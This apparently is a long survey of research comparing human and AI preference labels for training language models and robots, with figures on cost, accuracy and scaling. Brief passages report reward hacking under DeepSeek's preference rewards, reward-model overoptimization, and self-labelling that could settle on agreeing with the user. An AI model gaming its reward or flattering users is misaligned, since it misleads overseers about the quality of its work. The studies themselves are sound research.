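Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared human and AI labels directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a study at Google. They had a large language model, PaLM 2 Large, label pairs of Reddit post summaries and pairs of assistant replies that people had already compared. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2 model. Human evaluators judged the trained models' outputs.

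| Measure | Starting model | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences on summaries and helpfulness are not statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two agents directly, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness. Both reward models learned from the same number of pairs, so the exchange rate between AI and human labels was about one on these tasks. Lee and colleagues estimate that a human label costs $0.67 and an AI label $0.06, so the human labels cost about 11 times as much for similar results.

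The reward model trained on human labels predicted new human choices more accurately than the one trained on AI labels on all three tasks, including summaries (79.3% vs. 74.2%) and helpfulness (76.0% vs. 67.8%). Part of that advantage may come from learning the habits of a particular group of labellers, which would help the model predict that group's choices without making the agent any better for other people.

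Agreement also can't reach 100%, because people disagree with one another. In the summary dataset, two labellers agreed 73% to 77% of the time. If two people agree 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, each is right about 85% of the time, so even a perfect judge would match about 85% of their labels. PaLM 2 Large matched 78%, close to the rate between two labellers, but Lee and colleagues measured this only on pairs where the labeller had felt confident, and those are probably easier.

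PaLM 2 Large was much bigger than the agent it helped to train, an advantage that a frontier laboratory doesn't have. In another experiment on summaries, the labeller was the same size as the agent and agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs. Its labels still improved the agent. Evaluators preferred the trained agent to the starting model 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% achieved with the large labeller.

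Some of the improvement, however, came from writing longer summaries, which people tend to prefer. Adjusting for length cut the win rate over the starting model to 61% for the agent trained on human labels and 59% for the one trained on AI labels. An agent that has already made such easy improvements may need more accurate labels to improve further.

Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on human and AI labels together, but adding the AI labels brought no benefit. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same test.

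### Labels that a model makes for itself

PaLM 2 had at least received instructions about what makes a good summary. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave a model almost no guidance. They assumed that a model has already learned what "helpful" means from its reading, and that the right labels are the ones that best fit together under that meaning. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

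score = α × (sum of log P(each label, given all the other labels)) − number of contradictions

The first part measures mutual predictability, which is high when the model can predict each label from the others. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels predictable, so the second part subtracts points for contradictions, such as labeling A better than B and also B better than A. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

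Suppose the model has to mark four claims as true or false:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests.

Four claims can be labeled true or false in 16 ways, but only four of these avoid contradictions, since exactly one claim in each opposing pair can be true. One of the four approves of honesty and cheating, and another approves of lying and correct code. In these two, one label is a poor guide to the others. The remaining two approve of honesty and correct code, or of lying and cheating. The labels predict each other in both, but the model assigns a higher probability to honesty with correct code because it fits what people usually mean by "harmless".

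Checking every combination of labels for thousands of examples is infeasible, so the method searches for a high-scoring one. It first gives eight examples random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that drops during the search. A change that lowers the score by five points has a 61% chance of being kept at a temperature of 10 but less than a 1% chance at a temperature of 1. This lets the search escape a bad start and later settle on a set of labels. The model then trains on those labels.

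Wen and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of labels for the Alpaca dataset, in which people had compared pairs of answers from an assistant. They measured how often each version of the model predicted the majority choice of four people.

| Source of the training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% |
| The model itself | 68.0% |

The model's own labels were thus better than labels from individual people at predicting what most people preferred. This is plausible because each training example had a label from only one person, who might have been careless or had unusual taste, while the model applied one standard throughout. Asking several people about each example might have closed the gap, but it would have cost several times as much. The lead was small, at about 23 of the 933 test examples.

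The researchers then chose a task that models do much better than people, which was deciding which of two blog posts a man had written. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the right answers were known. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time. The model trained on its own labels was right 80% of the time, about as often as one trained on the true answers. On the examples meant for training, the annotators were right only 53.8% of the time, so their labels would have been nearly worthless even if free.

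A blogger's gender, however, is a fact that people can get wrong. When a lab wants to know which answer its users prefer, the users' choice is correct by definition, and a model can at best predict it.

### An assistant trained on its own labels

Wen and colleagues also tried the method on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. A version trained only to predict text labelled 5,000 pairs of answers according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant with the high-quality human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. The two scored the same on average. The assistant trained with the model's own labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

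The scores came from another reward model, the one for Claude 4 Opus, and the paper doesn't say what data trained it. If it was trained mainly on human labels, it should have favoured the human-labelled assistant, which would make the tie impressive. Human judgement would then still have defined success, even though it played no part in training the winner on chat and safety. But Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, so it may well have used AI labels to train this reward model too. In that case the reward model may favour the same kinds of answers that the self-labelled assistant was trained to give, and the assistant could have scored well for that reason alone.

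The results fit either explanation. Chat and safety leave more room for shared taste than mathematics does, so a biased grader would help the self-labelled assistant most in those areas. Wen and colleagues suspect instead that the human labels were better in mathematics and code. Having people compare the two assistants would help settle the question, but the paper reports no such test. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant trained on a model's own labels can score well with a strong reward model, which is weaker evidence than the preferences of Google's human evaluators.

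### Where the model's own labels go wrong

The same paper includes a task designed to make the method fail. The researchers pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun, then asked the model which of two poems was better without telling it about this preference. Its labels were no better than chance, because the model could only look for standards it already associated with good poetry, and mentioning the sun was not one of them.

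A one-sentence instruction would have solved the problem, since any language model can detect whether a poem mentions the sun. Human labels are harder to replace when people recognise what they like but can't describe it.

A model can also learn the wrong standard, which is worse than learning none. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use either no labels or only labels from much easier tasks. In place of Internal Coherence Maximization, they used a method that takes less compute, in which a model relabels the same examples over several rounds. The Llama models they tested date from 2024. None of the methods worked reliably on any of three harder kinds of dataset.

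A more noticeable feature of the data can mislead these methods. When the prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Nearly all the methods also sorted political statements by political leaning instead of by whether they were true. The substitute for Wen and colleagues' method made this mistake too, but avoided a similar one on a set of online comments.

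In one task, the methods had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after seeing examples of which at least 99% were safe. Only one method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. Its rate was 87% with the larger model, after training on labelled statements about which of two numbers is bigger.

On a mixture of mathematics problems and political opinions, the methods were about as confident in their verdicts on the opinions, which have no correct answer, as they were on the mathematics.

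These tests are mostly about truth rather than preference, but preference labels could fail in the same way. A model that prefers whichever answer agrees with the user will do so throughout the dataset, so its labels will look coherent. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people use these methods when they have no trusted labels to compare with. A few hundred trusted labels from people could reveal the mistake, if people can judge the task at all.

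### What human checking adds

The Skywork project gives the clearest measure of how much human checking improves AI labels. Liu and colleagues improved a reward model far more with human checking than with AI filtering alone. They also measured how often different labelling methods agreed with their gold labels, separating objective comparisons, such as whether code works, from subjective ones, where reasonable people may differ.

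| Who made the labels | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human checking | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human checking and similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

Agreement was six percentage points lower for AI alone than for people on objective comparisons and 13 points lower on subjective ones. Human checking raised the AI's agreement by 12 and 14 points, respectively. On subjective comparisons, this brought it only to about the level of people working without AI, and the human-labelled examples raised it well above that level.

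People who used AI tools and followed a strict protocol made the gold labels, which favours any method that resembles theirs. This may partly explain the low score for people alone and the high scores for the combined methods. But the project also compared reward models on public benchmarks, where this objection is weaker. Over eight rounds of curation, the average score rose from 71.0 to 74.2 when AI models filtered the data without human guidance, and to 79.0 when they filtered it with human guidance.

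The guidance was cheap for the amount of data it improved. A team of fewer than 20 annotators made 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 per label. That is roughly 100,000 labels for at most about $80,000, or a third of a cent for each of the 26 million pairs that Liu and colleagues kept.

### Comparisons with newer models

Human labels are still useful even though AI labellers have improved. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) took about 155,000 pairs of answers that visitors to the website Arena had compared, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label them again. They then trained small reward models and tested them on expert-level comparisons from the same site. A model trained on 45,000 human labels did better than one trained on 110,000 AI labels, and training on both sets did no better than training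 on the human labels alone.

One human label was therefore worth more than 2.4 AI labels here. That wouldn't justify paying ten times as much for a human label unless the AI labels had stopped helping. The test also favored the human labels because visitors to the same site had made the test labels, though a laboratory that wants to please a particular group of users has a similar reason to prefer labels from that group. Several of the researchers work for Arena, which depends on human votes.

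The two kinds of label worked better together when Driss and colleagues gave each example its own weight. Their program calculates how the finished reward model's error on 3,000 expert comparisons would change if a training example counted slightly more, then raises or lowers that example's weight accordingly. With these weights, the AI labels came much closer to the human ones, and the combination beat either kind alone. This helps explain why mixing the two kinds failed in the experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Banerjee and colleagues, which used human labels only as additional training examples. Here, as in the Skywork project, human labels also determined which AI labels to trust.

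AI preference labels may also be less reliable when AI judges disagree. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), three AI judges compared corrections of ungrammatical text, and four people checked 100 of the pairs. Where the people reached a consensus, the AI label matched it in 77.4% of pairs when the AI judges were unanimous and 57.9% when they split. The sample is small, but the result suggests sending split decisions to people, which the next section discusses.

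That wouldn't catch mistakes that all the judges share. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that existing reward models are much worse at picking the better of two stories when a person wrote the better one and an AI wrote the other. An agent trained on such rewards would move further from human writing, and several judges with the same bias could all rate the result highly. A reward model trained to recognise good human-written stories did better.

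The effect of a wrong label also depends on the training method. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) produced cheap labels by reading a model's internal activity. In a small human evaluation, a model trained on these labels won 76.2% of comparisons with one trained on 50,000 original labels. When the researchers switched to a training method that is more sensitive to mistakes, the model trained on the cheap labels did worse than the one trained on the original labels. A laboratory that tries only one method could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about its labels.

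### Whether the gap closes with capability

Some errors in AI labels become less common as the labeller improves. In Lee and colleagues' study, agreement with people on summaries rose from 62.7% with the smallest labeller to 73.8% with a medium one and 78.0% with the largest. Part of the reason is that small models often choose an answer because of its position. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, the smallest model picked the same position 56% of the time, compared with 18% for the largest. Internal Coherence Maximization also improved with model size. On a test of common misconceptions, it did worse than training on the true answers with an 8-billion-parameter model but roughly matched it with a 70-billion-parameter one.

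But a more capable model can also learn more from human labels. Wen and colleagues trained reward models from Claude 3.5 Haiku and the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 pairs, labeled either by humans or by the model itself, and tested them on a public benchmark. Haiku scored 0.69 with its own labels, slightly better than with human ones. Sonnet scored 0.79 with its own labels but did better with human ones. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, most of the reward models did little better than chance, while Sonnet trained on human labels reached 0.66. The stronger model apparently learned distinctions from these labels that the weaker one missed.

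The number of human labels also mattered. Both models did worse with 512 human labels than with 5,000 labels they had made themselves, by 15.2% for Haiku and 6% for Sonnet. A lab that could afford only a few hundred human labels would therefore have done better using the model's own, and even thousands of human labels would have helped only the stronger model.

This evidence comes from a single pair of models, and Wen and colleagues expect self-made labels to win once models are better than people at most of the tasks. The blog experiment supports that expectation for factual questions that people judge badly. But greater capability alone won't enable a model to predict which poems a stranger likes, and it didn't make the human labels for Claude 4 Sonnet redundant. The first labellers a laboratory can stop paying are those who know only what the model already knows, while skilled mathematicians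 and the people the agent is supposed to please can still give a stronger model new information.

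## Whether more human feedback keeps helping as agents improve

For OpenAI's first instruction-following models, a small amount of human feedback improved answers more than making the model 100 times larger did. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors to improve GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked models' answers to about 33,000. OpenAI used this feedback to train the InstructGPT models. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the answers of a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

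The feedback was so valuable partly because GPT-3 had the knowledge to answer many requests but often didn't treat them as requests. Adding a few examples of good answers to GPT-3's prompt cut InstructGPT's win rate against it from 85% to 71%. InstructGPT also followed instructions about computer code and in several languages, although both were rare in its training data, so it had apparently learned a general habit from the contractors. A laboratory needs to teach that habit only once, and current models already follow instructions, so new labels have to teach them something else.

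### Smaller gains for larger agents

In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues tested whether larger agents gain less from RLHF. They trained agents of different sizes with the same 32-billion-parameter reward model and averaged their scores on mathematics, programming and science questions. The gain fell from 4.4 percentage points for an agent with 9 billion parameters to 1.9 for one with 200 billion.

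A larger agent also has fewer mistakes left to correct. The 9-billion-parameter agent averaged about 32% before RLHF, so its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. The largest agent would have had to start at 71% for its gain of 1.9 points to remove the same share. That would have been an exceptional score in 2024, so RLHF probably removed a smaller share of the largest agent's errors.

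Training on more prompts didn't help for long either. Hou and colleagues used more than 200,000 prompts. The agent's scores on most of the reasoning tests rose quickly and then levelled off, while its scores from the reward model kept rising. The reward models continued to improve as their training data covered more questions, and new questions helped more than extra solutions to old ones.

These results are only partly about human feedback. About 60% of the reward model's data came from mathematics and programming, where it learned from answers labeled correct or incorrect. Human preferences mattered mainly for chat, which the main comparison of agent sizes left out.

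### How a reward model runs out

A reward model's scores can keep rising while the answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when this happens. Human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label comparisons and score the final answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels and had an agent optimise for the smaller models' scores.

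Let d be the square root of the agent's KL divergence from its starting point. If the agent writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, its true improvement is

R = d(α − βd)

and if it trains by reinforcement learning, the improvement is

R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how quickly quality rises at first, and β how quickly the reward model's mistakes offset the gain. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The first formula peaks at d = 2, where the improvement is 1.0 and the agent is choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing from 22,000 answers raises d to 3 and cuts the improvement to 0.75. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.2, the peak moves to d = 2.5 and the improvement rises to 1.25, so the laboratory can optimise harder before quality starts to fall.

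More labels generally produced a better reward model, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that point they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference, so extra computing couldn't replace new labels.

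Gao and colleagues also compared agents with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one improved less, as in Hou and colleagues' experiment, but both performed best at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the reward model overestimated their improvement by almost the same amount. So the larger agent doesn't seem to have improved less because it exploited the reward model's mistakes more.

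Some methods skip the reward model and train the agent directly on preference labels, but they still overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also describes these methods well.

Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple rule for how the gain depends on the number of labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the greatest possible improvement from M comparisons grows as √(log M). They compare training to picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, where each extra draw raises the expected best by less because exceptional draws are rare. They proved an upper limit of this form and tested it with 600 to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The formula explained 99% of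 the variation with their smallest reward model, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

On this curve, the value of one more label is proportional to 1/(M√(log M)). Increasing M from 10,000 to 100,000 labels cuts that value by a factor of about 11, so a label that was worth $10 to the laboratory is now worth about 90 cents. This happens even if AI labellers don't improve at all. If the agent learns the same things from AI labels, their value falls by the same factor. Whichever kind was the better buy under the break-even condition remains so, but eventually neither is worth buying.

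### Better questions

Aouad and colleagues' proof assumes the laboratory chooses which answers to compare before it sees any labels. If it can use earlier labels to choose later questions, each label may be worth much more. Asghari and colleagues tested this on a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, one of Google's open models.

In ordinary "offline" RLHF, people compare answers from the starting model, and the laboratory trains the agent afterwards. The labels become less relevant as the agent learns to write different answers. Asghari and colleagues instead updated the agent as the labels came in, and chose the comparisons in three steps:

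1. The current agent writes 16 answers to a prompt.
2. For each pair of answers, 100 small networks attached to the reward model estimate the chance that a person would choose the first.
3. The program asks for a label on the pair where those estimates vary most.

One prompt was to classify a comment about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The networks agreed most about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a choice would reveal almost nothing, and disagreed most about "positive" and "Neutral.", where a choice would show which answer was right. Christiano and colleagues had tried a similar rule in 2017, and it made some results worse, so the details of the rule evidently matter. Asghari and colleagues also needed to stop their agent from suddenly getting worse during training, so they added a small constant to every reward signal.

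Their method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. At $10 a label, that would save $1.8 million. The result suggests that the plateau in earlier experiments came at least partly from the training method, and that models could still learn more from preference labels.

Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million labels would match a billion offline ones. They fitted each method's win rate over the starting model with the curve

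w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants for each method. Their two comparisons imply that b is about twice as large for the new method. So if ten times as many labels cut the agent's losses by 20% under offline RLHF, they would cut them by about 38% under the new method. But the experiment had only 200,000 training prompts with one choice each, so a billion labels is 5,000 times more than the researchers tested.

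A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human labellers and also judged the final answers. It differs from real people in ways that help the new method. It scores each answer and chooses between them using the Bradley-Terry formula, which the agent's reward model also assumes. Its preferences are therefore never circular, and it doesn't get tired or overlook a mistake late in a long answer. Real labellers might find the most uncertain pairs the hardest to judge, which would make their answers less informative than the simulator's.

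People also take longer to reply. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes about 310 rounds, or 13 days if people need an hour per round. A million choices would take almost two years. Larger batches would be faster but lose some of the benefit of frequent updates.

Because a model supplied the labels, the experiment is equally good evidence that better questions make each AI label more useful. It doesn't show that human labels would benefit more. A lab would need to test both kinds with the same method before changing how much it spends on each.

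The choice of prompts matters as well. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that overall performance fell when researchers raised the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50%, probably because good prompts are scarce. Asghari and colleagues' method chooses which answers to compare, but they leave choosing the prompts for future work.

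### Asking people only about likely mistakes

A laboratory that wants to send people only the cases an AI labeller probably got wrong has to find those cases without already knowing the right answers. *RLTHF* looks for cases where the AI's label conflicts with a reward model trained on all the AI labels, rather than cases where several AI judges disagree.

GPT-4o first labels every pair of answers, and a reward model trains on those labels. For each pair, a program then subtracts the reward of the answer GPT-4o rejected from the reward of the one it chose. Suppose GPT-4o usually prefers accurate summaries but once chooses an inaccurate one. The reward model has learned the usual pattern from thousands of other pairs, so it gives the inaccurate summary a lower reward than the rejected one, and the difference is negative. When the program sorts all the pairs by this difference, that pair ends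 up near the bottom.

The program automatically reverses the labels at the bottom of the list, and people label the pairs just above them. A new reward model then trains on these human labels, each counted several times, and on AI labels from higher up the list. Training leaves out many of the doubtful pairs in between. The new model ranks the pairs again, people label another batch, and so on.

A human label is most valuable near the bottom of the list because it changes the training data only when it contradicts the AI label. Suppose GPT-4o mislabels 5% of the pairs at the top and 60% of those near the bottom. On average, people would have to check 20 pairs at the top to correct one mistake, but fewer than two near the bottom. At $1 a label, each correction would cost $20 at the top and $1.67 near the bottom.

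The researchers tested the method on two datasets, one of assistant replies and one of Reddit summaries. They used the labels to train a small agent, and an AI judge compared its answers with those of the starting model.

| Labels used for training | Win rate, assistant replies | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
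| GPT-4o, plus human labels on likely mistakes | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

In the two mixed versions, people labelled 6% of the pairs of assistant replies and 7% of the summaries. Each targeted human label raised the reward model's accuracy 15.9 times as much as a random one on replies, and 5.3 times as much on summaries.

How the program used the human labels mattered as much as which pairs people labelled. In another test on assistant replies, with the weaker GPT-4o mini as the AI labeller, the reward model was 75.7% accurate after five rounds without human labels. Adding human labels alone raised this to only 75.8%. When the program also gave those labels extra weight and left out doubtful pairs, accuracy reached 87.7%.

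However, the result that 6% or 7% of the labels can beat all of them comes from unusually consistent labels. The researchers trained a reward model on existing human labels, then reversed the 20% to 25% that didn't match its predictions. They used the resulting labels both as the truth and in place of new human labels. Another reward model can learn these labels more easily than the judgements of real people, who would probably disagree most on the difficult pairs the method sends them.

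The method can also miss a mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o always prefers longer answers, the reward model learns to prefer them too, and the affected pairs rise to the top of the list. People check a sample from the top to catch such mistakes, but it contains fewer than 0.1% of the 161,000 pairs of assistant replies, or at most 161. A mistake that affected 1% of the pairs at the top would appear only once or twice in the sample. A laboratory should therefore also buy some labels for cases where the AI appears to be right, because these can reveal mistakes that the ranking hides.

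### When robots stop needing corrections

In robotics, the need for human feedback can fall during training. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested a method called HIL-SERL, in which a person takes over when the robot goes wrong and the robot learns from the correction. After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, the robots succeeded every time on nearly all the tasks, which included fitting a memory module into a computer. They needed fewer interventions as training went on, and the total time people spent intervening fell sharply.

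The need for human help declines more slowly when the task is harder. *Res-HIL* (2026) tested an easy and a hard version of putting a peg in a hole, and the robot needed help for longer on the hard one.

Newer methods get more from each human correction or replace some corrections with automatic ones. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) used corrections more efficiently than HIL-SERL, cutting the average share of robot steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3% and raising the success rate from 58.0% to 82.5%. *UniIntervene* (2026) added an agent that can intervene itself, which cut the human intervention rate from 34.3% to 14.6% while success rose from 81% to 88%. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced human interventions with automatic ones based on a single demonstration.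 Training took no longer than with HIL-SERL on five of six tasks, though the tests didn't vary the starting conditions between attempts.

A falling intervention rate doesn't necessarily reduce what the laboratory pays per hour of training. Suppose an operator earns $60 an hour and has to watch the robot the whole time. If the robot needs correcting for 18 minutes of that hour, each minute of correction costs $3.33. If it needs only three minutes, each costs $20. The laboratory saves money when training ends sooner, or when robots can detect their own problems well enough for one operator to supervise several.

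The most useful kind of feedback can also change as the robot improves. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. The robots learned from demonstrations, corrections and their own unassisted attempts. A second model estimated how much longer the task would take from each moment, and the training treated actions as good if they led to faster progress than expected. This method more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate.

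Amin and colleagues found corrections useful mainly for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot actions it might not discover alone. Taking control of the robot disrupts the task, and even an expert can't reliably improve details such as overall speed this way. The robot had to learn those details from its own attempts, but people still labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. A laboratory could therefore stop paying for corrections on a task and still need people to judge the results.

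### Whether the next generation needs less

These experiments mostly show returns falling within one task, over a few hours of robot practice or a few hundred thousand labels. A lab planning its budget also needs to know whether its next models will gain less from the same number of labels. Falling returns within a task don't imply that they will. A new model may already have the skills the old labels were used to train, but it can also attempt harder tasks, where the first new labels might be as useful as InstructGPT's were.

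There is very little evidence on whether more human feedback keeps helping as agents improve. Hou and colleagues and Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes on the same tasks, but they didn't collect new human labels for successive generations of models. Their results show that a larger agent gains less from feedback on a task it already does better, but not how much it would gain from feedback on work the smaller agent couldn't attempt.

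Two other results suggest the opposite. Wen and colleagues found that Claude 4 Sonnet learned more from human labels than from its own, while the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. In *FLOORA*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026) trained small models at the software company Autodesk to draw floor plans for blocks of flats. Practising architects ranked the models' plans and corrected the best ones. The researchers then compared agents trained only on automatic checks, such as whether rooms overlap, with agents that also learned from a reward model fitted to the architects' rankings.

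An AI judge preferred the version trained on checks alone when the agent had 410 million parameters. The version also trained on the architects' preferences did better as the agents grew, and its lead was greatest at 1.7 billion parameters. The larger agents may have benefited more because the reward model grew with them, unlike in Hou and colleagues' experiment. But even the largest agent was very small by current standards, and the judge agreed with the architects only 77.5% of the time.

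The project also shows that human feedback can still help a lot at first in a new field. Before learning from the architects, the 0.6-billion-parameter model produced a plan that passed the checks within five attempts for 38% of real building outlines. Training on the corrected plans raised this to 74%, though it lowered the model's score on synthetic buildings. The gains generally shrank as the feedback grew from 1,500 to 9,000 examples, but unevenly. Some of the largest gains came with the last 1,500 examples, so a lab that stopped after one disappointing batch could have missed them.

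In a direct test, researchers would give several generations of models the same tasks and collect new human labels on each model's answers. They would then train each generation with, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of these labels, in addition to the best AI labels available at the time, and have people judge the results. None of these studies ran such a test, so falling returns on existing tasks are weak grounds for cutting the total budget. If the next model needs a fifth as many labels per task but takes on ten times as many tasks, the lab will need twice as many labels.

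## How far agents learn from checkable results without people

When an agent takes on new tasks, the easiest to add are those a program can grade, because one test works for any number of attempts. DeepSeek has published two experiments that show how far agents can learn from this kind of grading, one on problems with known answers and one on proofs, which can't be checked against a known answer.

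### Learning from a group of attempts

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason without giving it any worked solutions to imitate. They began with a model that had learned only to predict text, and repeated four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a question, each with its reasoning.
2. A program compares each final answer with a reference answer, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
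3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program does not score the reasoning, although a separate reward depends on whether the model has marked where its reasoning begins and ends. During training the model began to write longer answers, check its own steps and try other approaches.

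DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Training took 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million in total. Guo and colleagues put the computing cost at $202,000, or about four cents per attempt. Paying people even $1 to mark each attempt would have cost $5.3 million, so human grading of individual answers is clearly not worth buying for questions like these.

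Guo and colleagues argue that human-written solutions can hold a model back, because people often leave out the checking and rethinking that help a model reach the right answer.

New questions are still valuable because an agent learns less from old ones as it masters them. When all 16 answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that group. Once an agent answers a question correctly 99% of the time, this happens in 85% of groups. A stronger agent therefore needs harder questions, which a person or another system has to supply.

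### What DeepSeek put back

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, and its narrow training left it weak at writing and general questions. To make a usable product, DeepSeek started again from the same base model and trained DeepSeek-R1 in several stages. People first rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it, following these examples, and people checked the results. R1 learned to imitate thousands of these examples before it practised on checkable problems.

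The later stages added about 800,000 examples, including about 600,000 reasoning problems that an earlier version of R1 had answered correctly. The final stage also used reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Stage | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA) | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 after imitating readable examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
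| R1 after practice with automatic checks | 74.0% | 70.7% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 after the 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

Training with automatic checks raised R1's mathematics score by 15 points but its chat score by less than six. Chat improved most in the last stage, which relied little on human labels. The reward model for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. GPT-4 Turbo then graded the chat test, so the gain shows that training on one model's preferences raised the scores another model gave, not necessarily that people preferred the answers.

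DeepSeek used the preference rewards in only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek relied on human-made examples and kept reinforcement learning short for tasks that had no reliable reward.

People were therefore most useful for showing the model what readable reasoning looks like. A model could copy their style across a much larger set of examples, so the first few thousand human examples helped a lot, and another thousand would probably have added much less.

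### When the model sets its own questions

A model can also write the harder questions it needs. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model invents coding tasks and solves them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds one turns the input 3 into the output 7. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that gives 7, or write the program after seeing several inputs and outputs. Python runs the code to find the right answer, so nobody has to write one.

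The model also earns a reward for inventing tasks of suitable difficulty. If it solves a task in a fraction p of its attempts, the reward for proposing the task is 1 − p, except that tasks it never solves earn nothing. A task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved seven times earns 0.125. As the model improves, its old tasks earn less and it has to propose harder ones.

The best 7-billion-parameter version averaged 50.4% on coding and mathematics tests, compared with 48.6% for the best model trained on curated problems. But the two started from different models. The table compares models with the same starting point.

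| Starting model | Training on curated problems | Average score | Average with self-set tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 in mathematics | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500 in mathematics | 46.3% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 in coding | 44.3% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics problems | 20.5% | 19.2% |

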